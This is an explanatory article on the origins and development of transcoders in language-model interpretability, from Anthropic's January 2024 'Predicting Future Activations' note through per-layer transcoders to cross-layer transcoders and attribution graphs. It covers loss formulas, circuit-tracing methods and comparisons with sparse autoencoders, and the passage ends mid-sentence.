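# "Predicting Future Activations": Anthropic's January 2024 experiments and the transcoders that followed

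## What Anthropic tried in January 2024, and why

"Predicting Future Activations" is a short research note on how to look inside language models. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah published it in January 2024 in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations that a neural network has learned. Its main tool at the time was a small auxiliary network that reads a model's internal activity at one point and reproduces that activity in a form people can interpret. The four researchers proposed training the auxiliary network to predict the model's activity at a later point instead. "Later" here means further along in the model's computation on a given text, not later in the text.

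### Transformers, features and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies the function's outputs by a second matrix. Those outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons. One common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

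Both blocks add their outputs to the token's vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every block reads from it through one linear map and writes to it through another.

Looking at what each neuron responds to mostly fails as a way to understand an MLP, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect this happens because of superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This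 can work because only a few of the concepts are present at any one time.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a wide network with one hidden layer that takes in an activation vector x and tries to output the same vector. Researchers call its hidden units features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the standard version in this way, with f(x) for the list of feature activations:

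f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

loss(x) = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. The constant λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues had good results with this. They extracted 4,096 features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, including features for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences. When they replaced the real neuron activations with the SAE's output, the model kept 79% of the MLP's improvement to its predictions.

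### What the autoencoder left open

An SAE of this kind shows which features are present after the MLP has run, but not how the MLP produced them. For the Arabic script feature, Bricken and colleagues found 27 neurons with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude in the decoder vector, and the three largest were all negative. The single neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. This feature is not unusual. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features and a group of two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were dense combinations of neurons.

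Each of those neurons computes its own weighted sum of the residual stream and then applies a nonlinearity. To explain why the Arabic feature activated, one would have to find which neurons were active on this token, add up their positive and negative contributions, and pass the total through the feature's ReLU. The active neurons change from token to token, so the explanation may not carry over to the next sentence.

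The difficulty is all on the input side. On the output side, Bricken and colleagues could multiply a feature's decoder vector by the MLP's output matrix and by the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores. The result shows, to a good approximation, which tokens the feature makes more likely. Having only one layer in their model helped, but in deeper models too, the MLP's contribution to the residual stream is linear after the nonlinearity.

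Researchers had ways around the problem, such as changing one feature and measuring the effect on another, or approximating the MLP by its gradient. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the limitation of these methods with an example. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames, present before the MLP, causes another feature to appear after it. This doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays off on some other inputs where the Polish surname feature is present, because the experiment describes the MLP's behaviour only on that one input.

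### Three versions of the experiment

Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah begin their note by contrasting SAEs with networks that read a model's activations at one point and predict them at a later point. An SAE approximates the activations with a sparse representation, while these networks approximate a piece of the model's computation with a sparse computation. The team had been trying such networks in three places.

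| Version | What goes in | What the sparse network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity only | The MLP's neuron activations before the nonlinearity | The same neurons' activations after the nonlinearity |
| Whole MLP | The residual stream just before the MLP | The MLP's final output |
| Attention | The residual stream just before the attention block | The attention block's output to the residual stream |

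The nonlinearity-only version keeps the MLP's two matrices and replaces the step between them with the sparse network. That step is a simple function applied to each neuron separately, but neurons are hard for people to interpret. The sparse network is meant to approximate the step using units people can understand.

The whole-MLP version replaces the two matrices as well. The result is in effect a second MLP, with most of its units inactive on any given token. This design has stayed in use the longest, and researchers later named it the transcoder. In 2025 Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described their transcoders as sparse, extra-wide MLPs that serve as more interpretable replacements for a model's own.

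Attention is harder to imitate because an attention block moves information between tokens, which a network that works on one token at a time cannot do. The team instead used a wide attention block with a sparsity penalty, but had not settled on which penalty to use. The choice is easy in an SAE, because every feature has a single activation to push towards zero. An attention head has both an attention pattern over all the earlier tokens and the information it moves, and it is less obvious which of these should be sparse.

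Another note in the same collection, by Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly, suggests a reason to make the block wide. They built a toy problem with five "attentional features", each of which a single attention head could handle, and gave a network only two heads to represent them. The network packed the five features into the two heads in a geometric arrangement much like the one in earlier toy models of superposition. The effect depended on the information-moving weights being sparse; the researchers tended not to see it with dense weights. If real models pack attention features together in the same way, a block with more heads than the original might separate them.

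All three versions tested in January stay within a single layer, although the general proposal would also allow a sparse network to read activations at one layer and predict those several layers later. In the nonlinearity-only version, the predicted activations are just one arithmetic step after the ones the network reads.

### Why prediction makes circuits easier to trace

The researchers saw a "major benefit" in this for circuit analysis, which finds the components of a model that combine to produce a given behaviour.

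Suppose whole-MLP sparse networks replace the MLPs at layers 3 and 7. When a layer 3 feature activates, it adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so this contribution remains a separate term. A layer 7 feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the whole stream. That equals the sum of the encoder vector's dot products with each term, so the layer 3 feature's direct contribution to the layer 7 feature's input can be separated exactly from the other contributions. The layer 7 feature then applies its nonlinearity to the total and writes its own decoder vector to the stream, where features in later layers can read it in the same way.

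So the direct link between the two features depends on one decoder vector and one encoder vector. Both are fixed weights, so a researcher can compare them without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues later turned this into an explicit formula. The nonlinearity-only version works in much the same way, except that the link also passes through the MLP's own matrices, since a neuron's activation before the nonlinearity is a linear function of the residual stream. With an SAE on the neuron activations, the path from the stream to a feature passes through the nonlinearities of many neurons and then the feature's own.

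Elhage and colleagues had already used this algebra in 2021 on transformers that have attention blocks and no MLPs. They multiplied one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights to get what they called virtual weights, which directly measure how much of the earlier layer's output the later layer reads. They also noticed that if one records each head's attention pattern and holds it fixed, the model's output scores become a linear function of the input tokens. One can then expand the model into a sum of paths from input to output and study the paths one by one.

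MLPs blocked this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the nonlinearity prevents one from carrying the linear expansion through an MLP, and that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their method could reach less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs. They could multiply the weights on one side of a neuron to see which tokens excite it, either directly or through an attention head, and multiply the weights on the other side to see which outputs it promotes. But they had few neurons worth applying this procedure to, because they had found few they could interpret.

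The January proposal keeps the same method but uses the sparse network's features in place of neurons. If those features are interpretable, they can fill the role intended for interpretable neurons, and the expansion can go through MLP features to attention heads and output scores.

Two conditions carry over from the 2021 framework. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can trace what information a head moved but cannot explain why the head attended where it did. It also sets aside the rescaling of the residual stream before each block, which Elhage and colleagues said can mostly be folded into the neighbouring weights. Predictive networks also have a problem that SAEs do not have in the same form. An SAE describes the activations the MLP actually produced and leaves the MLP's computation in place, while a predictive network replaces that computation with a different one. The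 two networks can produce the same outputs through different steps, and nothing in the training objective rules this out.

### What the team could report

The evidence in the note is thin, as the researchers acknowledged. Both MLP versions produced interpretable features, but the researchers could not yet say with confidence whether these were better or worse than the features of their ordinary SAEs. Work on the attention version was in its "very early stages". The note does not name the model, give figures for accuracy or sparsity, or show any example features or circuits. In the introduction to the collection, Anthropic asked readers to treat everything in it like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

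The case for the idea therefore rested on the algebra, which is sound whatever the experiments show. It was an open question whether the features were good enough to be worth connecting, and the field had no standard for settling it or for judging between SAEs and predictive networks. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on manual inspection and rough indicators. Elsewhere in the January collection, Jermyn, Templeton, Batson, Trenton Bricken and Olah describe SAEs on very small networks that classify handwritten digits. They found features that looked interpretable, each matching one way of drawing a digit, but no clear sign that these were the network's "true features" and not just clusters of similar images.

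### Two independent attempts

Others had released code for the whole-MLP version before Anthropic's January experiments. In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks and Mueller (2023) released SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, along with the training code. The code included an experimental option called the "MLP stretcher", a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. They credit this option to a suggestion by Max Li. The post came out after Anthropic's SAE paper of October 4, 2023, and another post had linked to it by December 21.

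The stretchers were based on the idea that features might be what the neurons of a sufficiently large model would look like, so one should imitate the MLP with a much larger one. In Marks and Mueller's example, a sparse MLP with 16,384 hidden neurons imitates one with 1,024. They thought the results "seemed decent" but decided not to take the idea further. They published statistics for their SAEs but not for the stretchers, so readers can't judge how good the results were.

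A contributor to the online forum LessWrong gave more detail and called the method distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. The network being imitated was the second MLP of a two-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The new network had four times as many hidden neurons, and its loss combined the error in predicting the MLP's output with a sparsity penalty.

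About 29% of the imitation's units had decoder vectors almost identical to those of neurons in the original, or roughly one copy per original neuron. These copies activated far more often than the other units, were no easier to interpret than the original neurons, and accounted for most of the reconstruction. Even at the weakest penalty, the imitation's reconstruction error was 3.30, against 1.08 for an SAE of the same width. A stronger penalty shifted some of the reconstruction from the copies to the sparse features, but past a certain strength, units began to die (that is, never to activate) and the error rose again. The experimenter also rated the first 50 units of each network for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 4. The SAE's features averaged 3.18, the imitation's sparse features 2.83 and the neuron copies 1.15.

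The ratings come from one person and small samples, so the gap between 2.83 and 3.18 is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap in error is much larger, but the comparison favours the SAE, because an SAE receives the same vector it has to output, while the imitation has to compute its target from a different input.

A less conspicuous result, which bears more directly on Anthropic's argument, is that the copies matched the original neurons almost perfectly in their decoder vectors but poorly in their encoder vectors. The encoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, where identical directions would give 1. Yet in the one pair that the experimenter plotted, the copy's activations had a correlation of 0.99 with the original neuron's. Evidently, two very different encoder vectors can give nearly the same activations on the data used. In a toy test with a single neuron,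 the decoder vector settled quickly, while the encoder vector took much longer or failed to settle, depending on the setup. Anyone who reads connections between features straight from the weights relies on the encoder vectors, which training seems to determine least.

The experimenter concluded that distillation was worse than an SAE. They also argued that a model may build up a single feature over several consecutive MLPs. An imitation of one MLP would miss that feature, while an SAE on the residual stream could pick it up once it was complete. The same objection applies to Anthropic's versions, which also stayed inside one layer.

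Noa Nabeshima replied that sparse MLPs were still worth pursuing and probably just needed a stronger penalty. Nabeshima had trained some with 20,000 neurons on a four-layer TinyStories model. At weak penalties, the neuron copies appeared in every layer but the first. They had almost disappeared at the strongest penalty, and nearly all the units that still activated there looked interpretable. Replacing an MLP with its sparse version made the model's predictions only modestly worse. In the first layer, for example, deleting the MLP raised the model's loss from 1.13 to 3.72, while replacing it raised the loss only to 1.24, which recovers 96% of the difference. The figures for the other three layers were 93%, 81% and 86%.

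Nabeshima compared these numbers with the 79% that Bricken and colleagues had reported for their SAE, but noted that the setups were quite different and warned that neurons in TinyStories models might be unusually easy to interpret. Anthropic had also measured how closely the imitation matched the MLP's output vector, while Nabeshima measured how much the replacement hurt the model's predictions. A replacement's output can differ considerably from the MLP's in directions that hardly affect the predictions. Nabeshima's reply makes it likely that the neuron copies came from the choice of penalty and not from a fixed defect of imitating an MLP. It adds little to Anthropic's comparison with SAEs, because Nabeshima did not train an SAE on the same model.

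## Transcoders and the first circuits through MLPs, 2024

By the end of April 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had named the whole-MLP version of Anthropic's idea the transcoder, given a formula for tracing circuits and run a first round of tests. They published this work in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research. Their paper followed in June and appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, later that year. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), one of several later comparisons, credits them with the first rigorous evaluation of the method.

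In their paper, Dunefsky and colleagues list two earlier names for transcoders, "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", and write that neither proposal had gone into detail. They also thank Joshua Batson, one of the four people behind the January note, for a discussion that led them to investigate transcoders. Anthropic therefore influenced the work, though perhaps more through this conversation than through the note.

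In the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues credit Nanda with the idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. Nanda supervised the project in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Dunefsky worked out the mathematics and carried out the case studies, and Chlenski trained the transcoders for GPT2-small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Anthropic's researchers had already named circuit analysis as the main benefit of predictive networks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda added a way to do it and evidence about how well it worked.

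Dunefsky and colleagues heard the word "transcoder" on the "MATS grapevine" and could not say who coined it. Lee Sharkey (2024) had used it in print four weeks earlier, in *Sparsify*, for a network that maps the SAE features of one layer to the SAE features of the next. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder instead learns its own features and stands in for an MLP.

### One change to the loss

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE and differs only in its loss. If x is the vector that enters the MLP, z(x) the list of feature activations and TC(x) the transcoder's output, then

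loss(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

This loss has the same sparsity penalty as an SAE's and differs only in the first term. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, so its first term has x in place of MLP(x).

Training a transcoder requires activations from both sides of the MLP, which Dunefsky and colleagues named as the only drawback they had found that SAEs do not share. They had expected a worse drawback, lower accuracy, because a transcoder has to learn what the MLP computes as well as a sparse description of the result.

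### The strength of a connection

Because the residual stream is a sum, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature's input is a separate term, and a short formula gives its size. If feature i has activation zᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer has encoder vector eⱼ, then

contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues call the dot product the input-invariant part of the connection because it depends only on trained weights.

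Suppose the residual stream had just two dimensions, with dᵢ = (0.5, 1.0) and eⱼ = (1.0, 0.4). The connection is 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.9, and it is the same for every token. When feature i has an activation of 2, it contributes 1.8 to the input of feature j. When its activation is 0.5, it contributes 0.45. A negative connection would mean that feature i suppresses feature j.

With SAEs there is no such constant, because the gradients used to link SAE features across an MLP run through the MLP's nonlinearity and so differ from one input to the next. Researchers can average these gradients over many inputs, but the average gives no information about any particular input.

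The formula is exact for a model whose MLPs are transcoders. When applied to the original model, it leaves out the transcoders' errors. It also treats the rescaling of the stream before each block as a constant factor.

Features can also influence each other across tokens, through attention heads. Each head has a matrix, W_OV, that turns what it reads at one token into what it writes at another. Multiplying eⱼ by the transpose of this matrix gives a vector representing what feature j would respond to at the source token if the head were attending there. One can compare this vector with the decoder vectors of earlier features in the usual way, then multiply the result by the head's actual attention to the source token. Like the 2021 framework, the method takes the attention patterns as given.

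### From single connections to circuits

The same dot product can link a feature to the vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, the vector with which it enters the model. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding to measure how strongly that token would directly excite the feature. They call the resulting list a de-embedding, and they can compute it without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

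To trace a whole circuit, the researchers choose a feature and a token on which it is active, and search backwards:

1. Compute the contribution of every earlier feature, at this token and at previous ones, and keep the k largest. This gives k paths with two nodes each.
2. For the earliest feature on each path, find its own k largest contributors. There are now up to k² paths with three nodes.
3. Discard all but the k most important of these, and repeat until the paths are as long as desired.
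4. Merge the paths into one graph, adding up the contributions wherever paths share a feature or a link.

Extra nodes represent the transcoders' errors, the constant terms and the discarded paths, so that the contributions into each node still add up to the right total. The search is greedy and never returns to a path it has dropped, so the graph can lose many small contributions that matter together. The code released with the forum post includes a study of a feature for the word "caught", with an example in which the search missed part of the model's computation.

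### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

This is useful only if the transcoders imitate the MLPs well and have interpretable features. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs with a range of sparsity penalties on one layer each of GPT2-small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the MLP's output with each trained network's output and measured how much the model's predictions worsened on 3.2 million tokens of web text, and how many features were active on an average token.

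At a given level of sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers lacked the computing power to tune the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for both methods. They tuned it on transcoders and used it for the SAEs too, and they acknowledged that better settings might put SAEs ahead.

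The GPT2-small comparison could also show only a small difference at most. Replacing the chosen MLP's output with its average over the whole dataset, which removes everything the MLP does in response to a particular text, hurt the model's predictions only slightly. The measure ignores errors that do not affect the predictions, which makes it more lenient than the reconstruction error on which the earlier LessWrong imitation had done much worse than an SAE.

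To compare interpretability, the researchers drew 50 random features from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the inputs of the same MLP. They shuffled the features and looked at the passages that activated each one most, without knowing which network the feature came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, and another eight of each possibly so. That left one transcoder feature and four SAE features that they judged uninterpretable. With samples this small, the difference between 41 and 38 does not show that either kind of feature is more interpretable.

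The researchers mention a larger difference only in passing. Of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and six from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. This may be due more to where the SAE was applied than to the method itself, because an SAE on the MLP's inputs describes everything in the residual stream at that point, including simple information about the current token.

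A circuit that runs through many layers depends on many transcoders, so replacing one MLP is a mild test. In the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs of GPT2-small with transcoders at once. The model's loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, or to 4.06 if they left the first and last MLPs in place. The rise to 4.23 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by almost half on (geometric) average. They called this decent fidelity. The result shows that the transcoders capture much of what the MLPs do, but the model with all 12 MLPs replaced is clearly a worse language model than GPT2-small. They did not know whether transcoders and SAEs make the same kinds of errors.

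### Identifying features without seeing the text

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Dunefsky and colleagues worried that researchers who do this first will look for a circuit that fits their interpretation and overlook signs that the method is faulty. So they carried out nine "blind case studies" on features from layer 8 of GPT2-small (the ninth layer, since numbering starts at zero). They could compute activations and circuits on a prompt but could not look at its tokens. They could also use anything derived from the weights alone, including de-embeddings.

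The one they describe at greatest length concerns feature 355. They ran the search on a prompt where the feature was strongly active at token 37 and found contributions from that token and several earlier ones.

| Token | Contributing feature | Strongest connections to it | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Layer 0, feature 10109 | The token "(" | Opening parenthesis |
| 35 | Layer 6, feature 21046 | Two layer 0 features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames | Surname |
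| 36 | Layer 0, feature 13196 | "1973", "1971", "1967", "1966" | Year |
| 37 | Layer 0, features 16632 and 9188 | Variants of the semicolon | Semicolon |
| 37 | Layer 6, feature 11831 | The same two semicolon features | Semicolon |

The pattern of an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon led the researchers to guess that feature 355 responds to the semicolon between two references in an academic citation. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature whose top tokens included "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers then read the text and found that feature 355 activated most strongly on semicolons in citations, and that the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The feature also activated more weakly on semicolons in ordinary parentheses, so their guess was right but somewhat too narrow.

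This result is less impressive than it first looks, because the rules allowed the researchers to see which layer 0 features were active on the prompt. These features tend to respond to single tokens, so much of the text can be reconstructed from their de-embeddings. The researchers did this at three positions in the study of feature 355. To prevent it in six other studies, they also barred themselves from using any information about which layer 0 features were active.

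In the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues mention a failed blind study, which they included in their code for transparency. They could not guess that the feature activates on economic statistics until they had looked at the examples. Nine features from one layer of a small model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the researchers were grading their own guesses. But the studies show that at least some features can be identified from their connections, without reading the text.

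### The "greater-than" circuit

The team also tried the method on GPT2-small's tendency to continue the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had already traced this behaviour to a circuit in which the layer 10 MLP plays an important part, and had studied that MLP neuron by neuron.

On a single prompt, the transcoder search agreed with the earlier work in pointing to the layer 10 MLP, with the information arriving through one attention head in layer 9. The researchers then ran all 100 versions of the prompt, with starting years from 1700 to 1799, and picked out the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. They traced these back through the attention head to layer 0 and found features for two-digit numbers among the strongest connections, whether they measured the connections with activations or with weights alone. Only 100 of GPT2-small's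 more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Each of the most variable layer 10 features responds to starting years in a certain range, raising the scores of years after that range and lowering those of years before it. A handful of such features could together approximate a "greater than" operation.

To test whether this description was more compact than one using neurons, the researchers kept only the k most variable features, or the k most variable neurons, and set the rest to zero. They scored the model on how much more probability it gave to valid end years than to invalid ones. When k was below 24, the features did better, and a few of them recovered most of the original model's performance.

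When the researchers added the 24th feature, number 5315, the score dropped sharply. This feature raises the scores of all years about equally, so it doesn't help choose between them. The researchers also plotted the results without feature 5315. Removing it makes transcoders look better in the comparison, but they could identify the feature as harmful only by seeing the score fall. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP on this task. The simple mechanism therefore describes the transcoder well but the MLP only approximately.

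### How much the weights reveal on their own

The most distinctive claim for transcoders is that their weights describe connections that hold for every input. But the formula multiplies each connection by an activation, so a strong connection from a rarely active feature seldom matters. For example, by weights alone, the layer 6 surname feature's strongest connections from layer 0 come from the two surname features in the table above. On one input that Dunefsky and colleagues show in the forum post, however, three other layer 0 features contributed most.

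They measured the problem on two features. For each, they ranked all the features in one earlier layer by connection strength and again by average contribution over a dataset, then checked how far the tops of the two lists agreed.

| Feature and earlier layer | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, feature 12450, from layer 0 | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Layer 8, feature 89, from layer 2 | 30% | 25% | 14% |

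Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the weights are a decent guide to which connections matter. That seems generous for the layer 8 feature, where the list based on weights omitted seven of the ten largest contributors in practice. The overlap is still far above chance, since each list draws on thousands of features. But the researchers had results for only two features, which they had come across during other work, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical. Some strong connections may also link features that are hardly ever active on the same text, a form of interference that Anthropic's researchers examined in 2025.

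One remedy would be to train transcoders to have few strong connections. In the discussion under the forum post, Dunefsky described an attempt that penalized connections between a transcoder's features and the features of an SAE on the MLP's output. Many of the resulting transcoder features responded to several unrelated things, and the connections looked strange. Dunefsky put the idea aside, though a modified version might still work.

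## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, October 2024 to March 2025

Each transcoder that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained stood in for a single MLP, but researchers at Anthropic came to suspect that this unit was often too small. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary whose features can read from and write to several layers. Three of its six authors, Templeton, Batson and Olah, had also written the January note, and they again presented the work as preliminary.

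### Features that span several layers

One reason for the change is that several layers may compute a feature together. Neighbouring layers are almost parallel, since each reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, though the later layer's input also includes the earlier one's output. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, training may spread one step over two layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. A LessWrong contributor had raised much the same objection to imitating one MLP at a time.

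Brian Chen and Olah describe a related case in another note from Anthropic's January 2024 collection. They had trained a one-layer model to have sparse activations. One of its neurons responded mainly to three unrelated patterns, and no other neuron distinguished between them. The model still made sensible predictions for each pattern because its output depended on the neuron together with the rest of the residual stream. An analysis of the MLP alone would have missed half of the representation.

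The other reason is that features persist. Suppose features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream from layer L onwards, and the MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3. Separate SAEs on the five layers from L to L+4 would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three. In a diagram of the circuit that used the SAE features, most of the arrows would show only that a feature at one layer causes the same feature at the next.

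### Crosscoders and their cost

A crosscoder feature has one activation but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. With a_l(x) for the model's activations at layer l, and d_i,l for the decoder vector of feature i at that layer, the basic version is

f(x) = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l a_l(x) + b_enc)

â_l(x) = W_dec,l f(x) + b_dec,l

loss(x) = Σ_l ‖a_l(x) − â_l(x)‖² + Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖

The separate decoder vectors mattered because a typical feature's direction changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the feature remained strong, as Lindsey and colleagues found in an 18-layer model. A method that looked for the same direction at every layer would fail to track such features.

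The variants differ in which layers a feature can read and write.

| Version | A feature reads | A feature helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers covered | The same layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal, as a "cross-layer transcoder" | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

An acausal crosscoder can use activations at layer 10 to reconstruct layer 1, so it cannot describe the model's computation. The cross-layer transcoder applies the January 2024 idea of predicting future activations without restricting it to one layer.

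Training an acausal crosscoder over 18 layers takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs that each have as many features as the whole crosscoder. When Lindsey and colleagues held the total number of features equal, the crosscoder achieved a much lower loss than the SAEs, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice the computation to reach the same loss. The weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one, though it needed three to four times as many features to match its performance. The crosscoder's clearest advantage was that it described the model far more concisely than the SAEs when each feature was counted only once for the whole model.

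Shorter circuits can also omit steps in the model's computation. Suppose a layer 10 feature depends on a feature that first appeared in layer 1. A crosscoder lets a researcher trace the influence straight back to layer 1, even if the layers in between helped maintain the feature. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

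They also noted that a strictly causal crosscoder cannot capture what attention blocks compute. One option they were considering was to use it only for the MLPs and hold the attention patterns fixed, as in the 2021 framework.

### The cross-layer transcoder

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a complete method on that option. All four people who wrote the January 2024 note are among the paper's 27 authors, and Batson is the corresponding author. Brian Chen and Andy Jones, who wrote a note with Batson on identifying circuits with features for Anthropic's March 2024 updates, are also among the 27.

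In their cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, each feature belongs to one layer. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the list of activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ the prediction of the MLP's output y_ℓ, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k=1…ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The second equation adds up the contributions of features in layer ℓ and every earlier layer. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimize the sum of two losses:

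L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

Here W_dec,ℓ,i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than Dunefsky and colleagues' penalty, which keeps growing with the activation.

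The team trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

| Model | Features in total | Reconstruction error, largest CLT | Active features per token, largest CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 300,000 to 10 million | About 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300,000 to 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

With the same total number of features, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and automated measures of interpretability. That comparison favors CLTs, because their features have many more decoder vectors. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about as good on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but CLTs need fewer features to reach a given level of performance.

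The CLT's more distinctive advantage is that it produces shorter circuits. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the rescaling before each block then shrinks older information relative to newer, so later layers have to amplify whatever the model still needs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed this amplification as a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced that path to features in layer 1.

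But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT's graph leaves this out. If the original model also works this way, the CLT's path is shorter because it misrepresents the mechanism, a risk Lindsey and colleagues had described in October.

Ameisen and colleagues expected that other groups could get interesting results without CLTs, by using per-layer transcoders or even neurons. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

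### Building an attribution graph

The process starts with a replacement model, in which the CLT's predictions replace every MLP's output while the attention blocks run as usual. Small errors in early layers can build up because they alter the inputs to later layers.

To measure how often the replacement model's predictions matched the original's, the researchers used short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, leaving out its books. They excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. On these tokens, the replacement model with the largest CLT had the same top prediction as the original 50% of the time. Since the original was always right on these tokens, the replacement was wrong on half of them. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

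For this reason, the researchers study a *local* replacement model, built separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold these fixed. At every token and layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction. These steps guarantee that the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach that output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to changes in their internal activations.

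The attribution graph is a map of the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues describe the logic for building it as "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to CLTs. The edge from feature s to feature t is again an activation times a weight:

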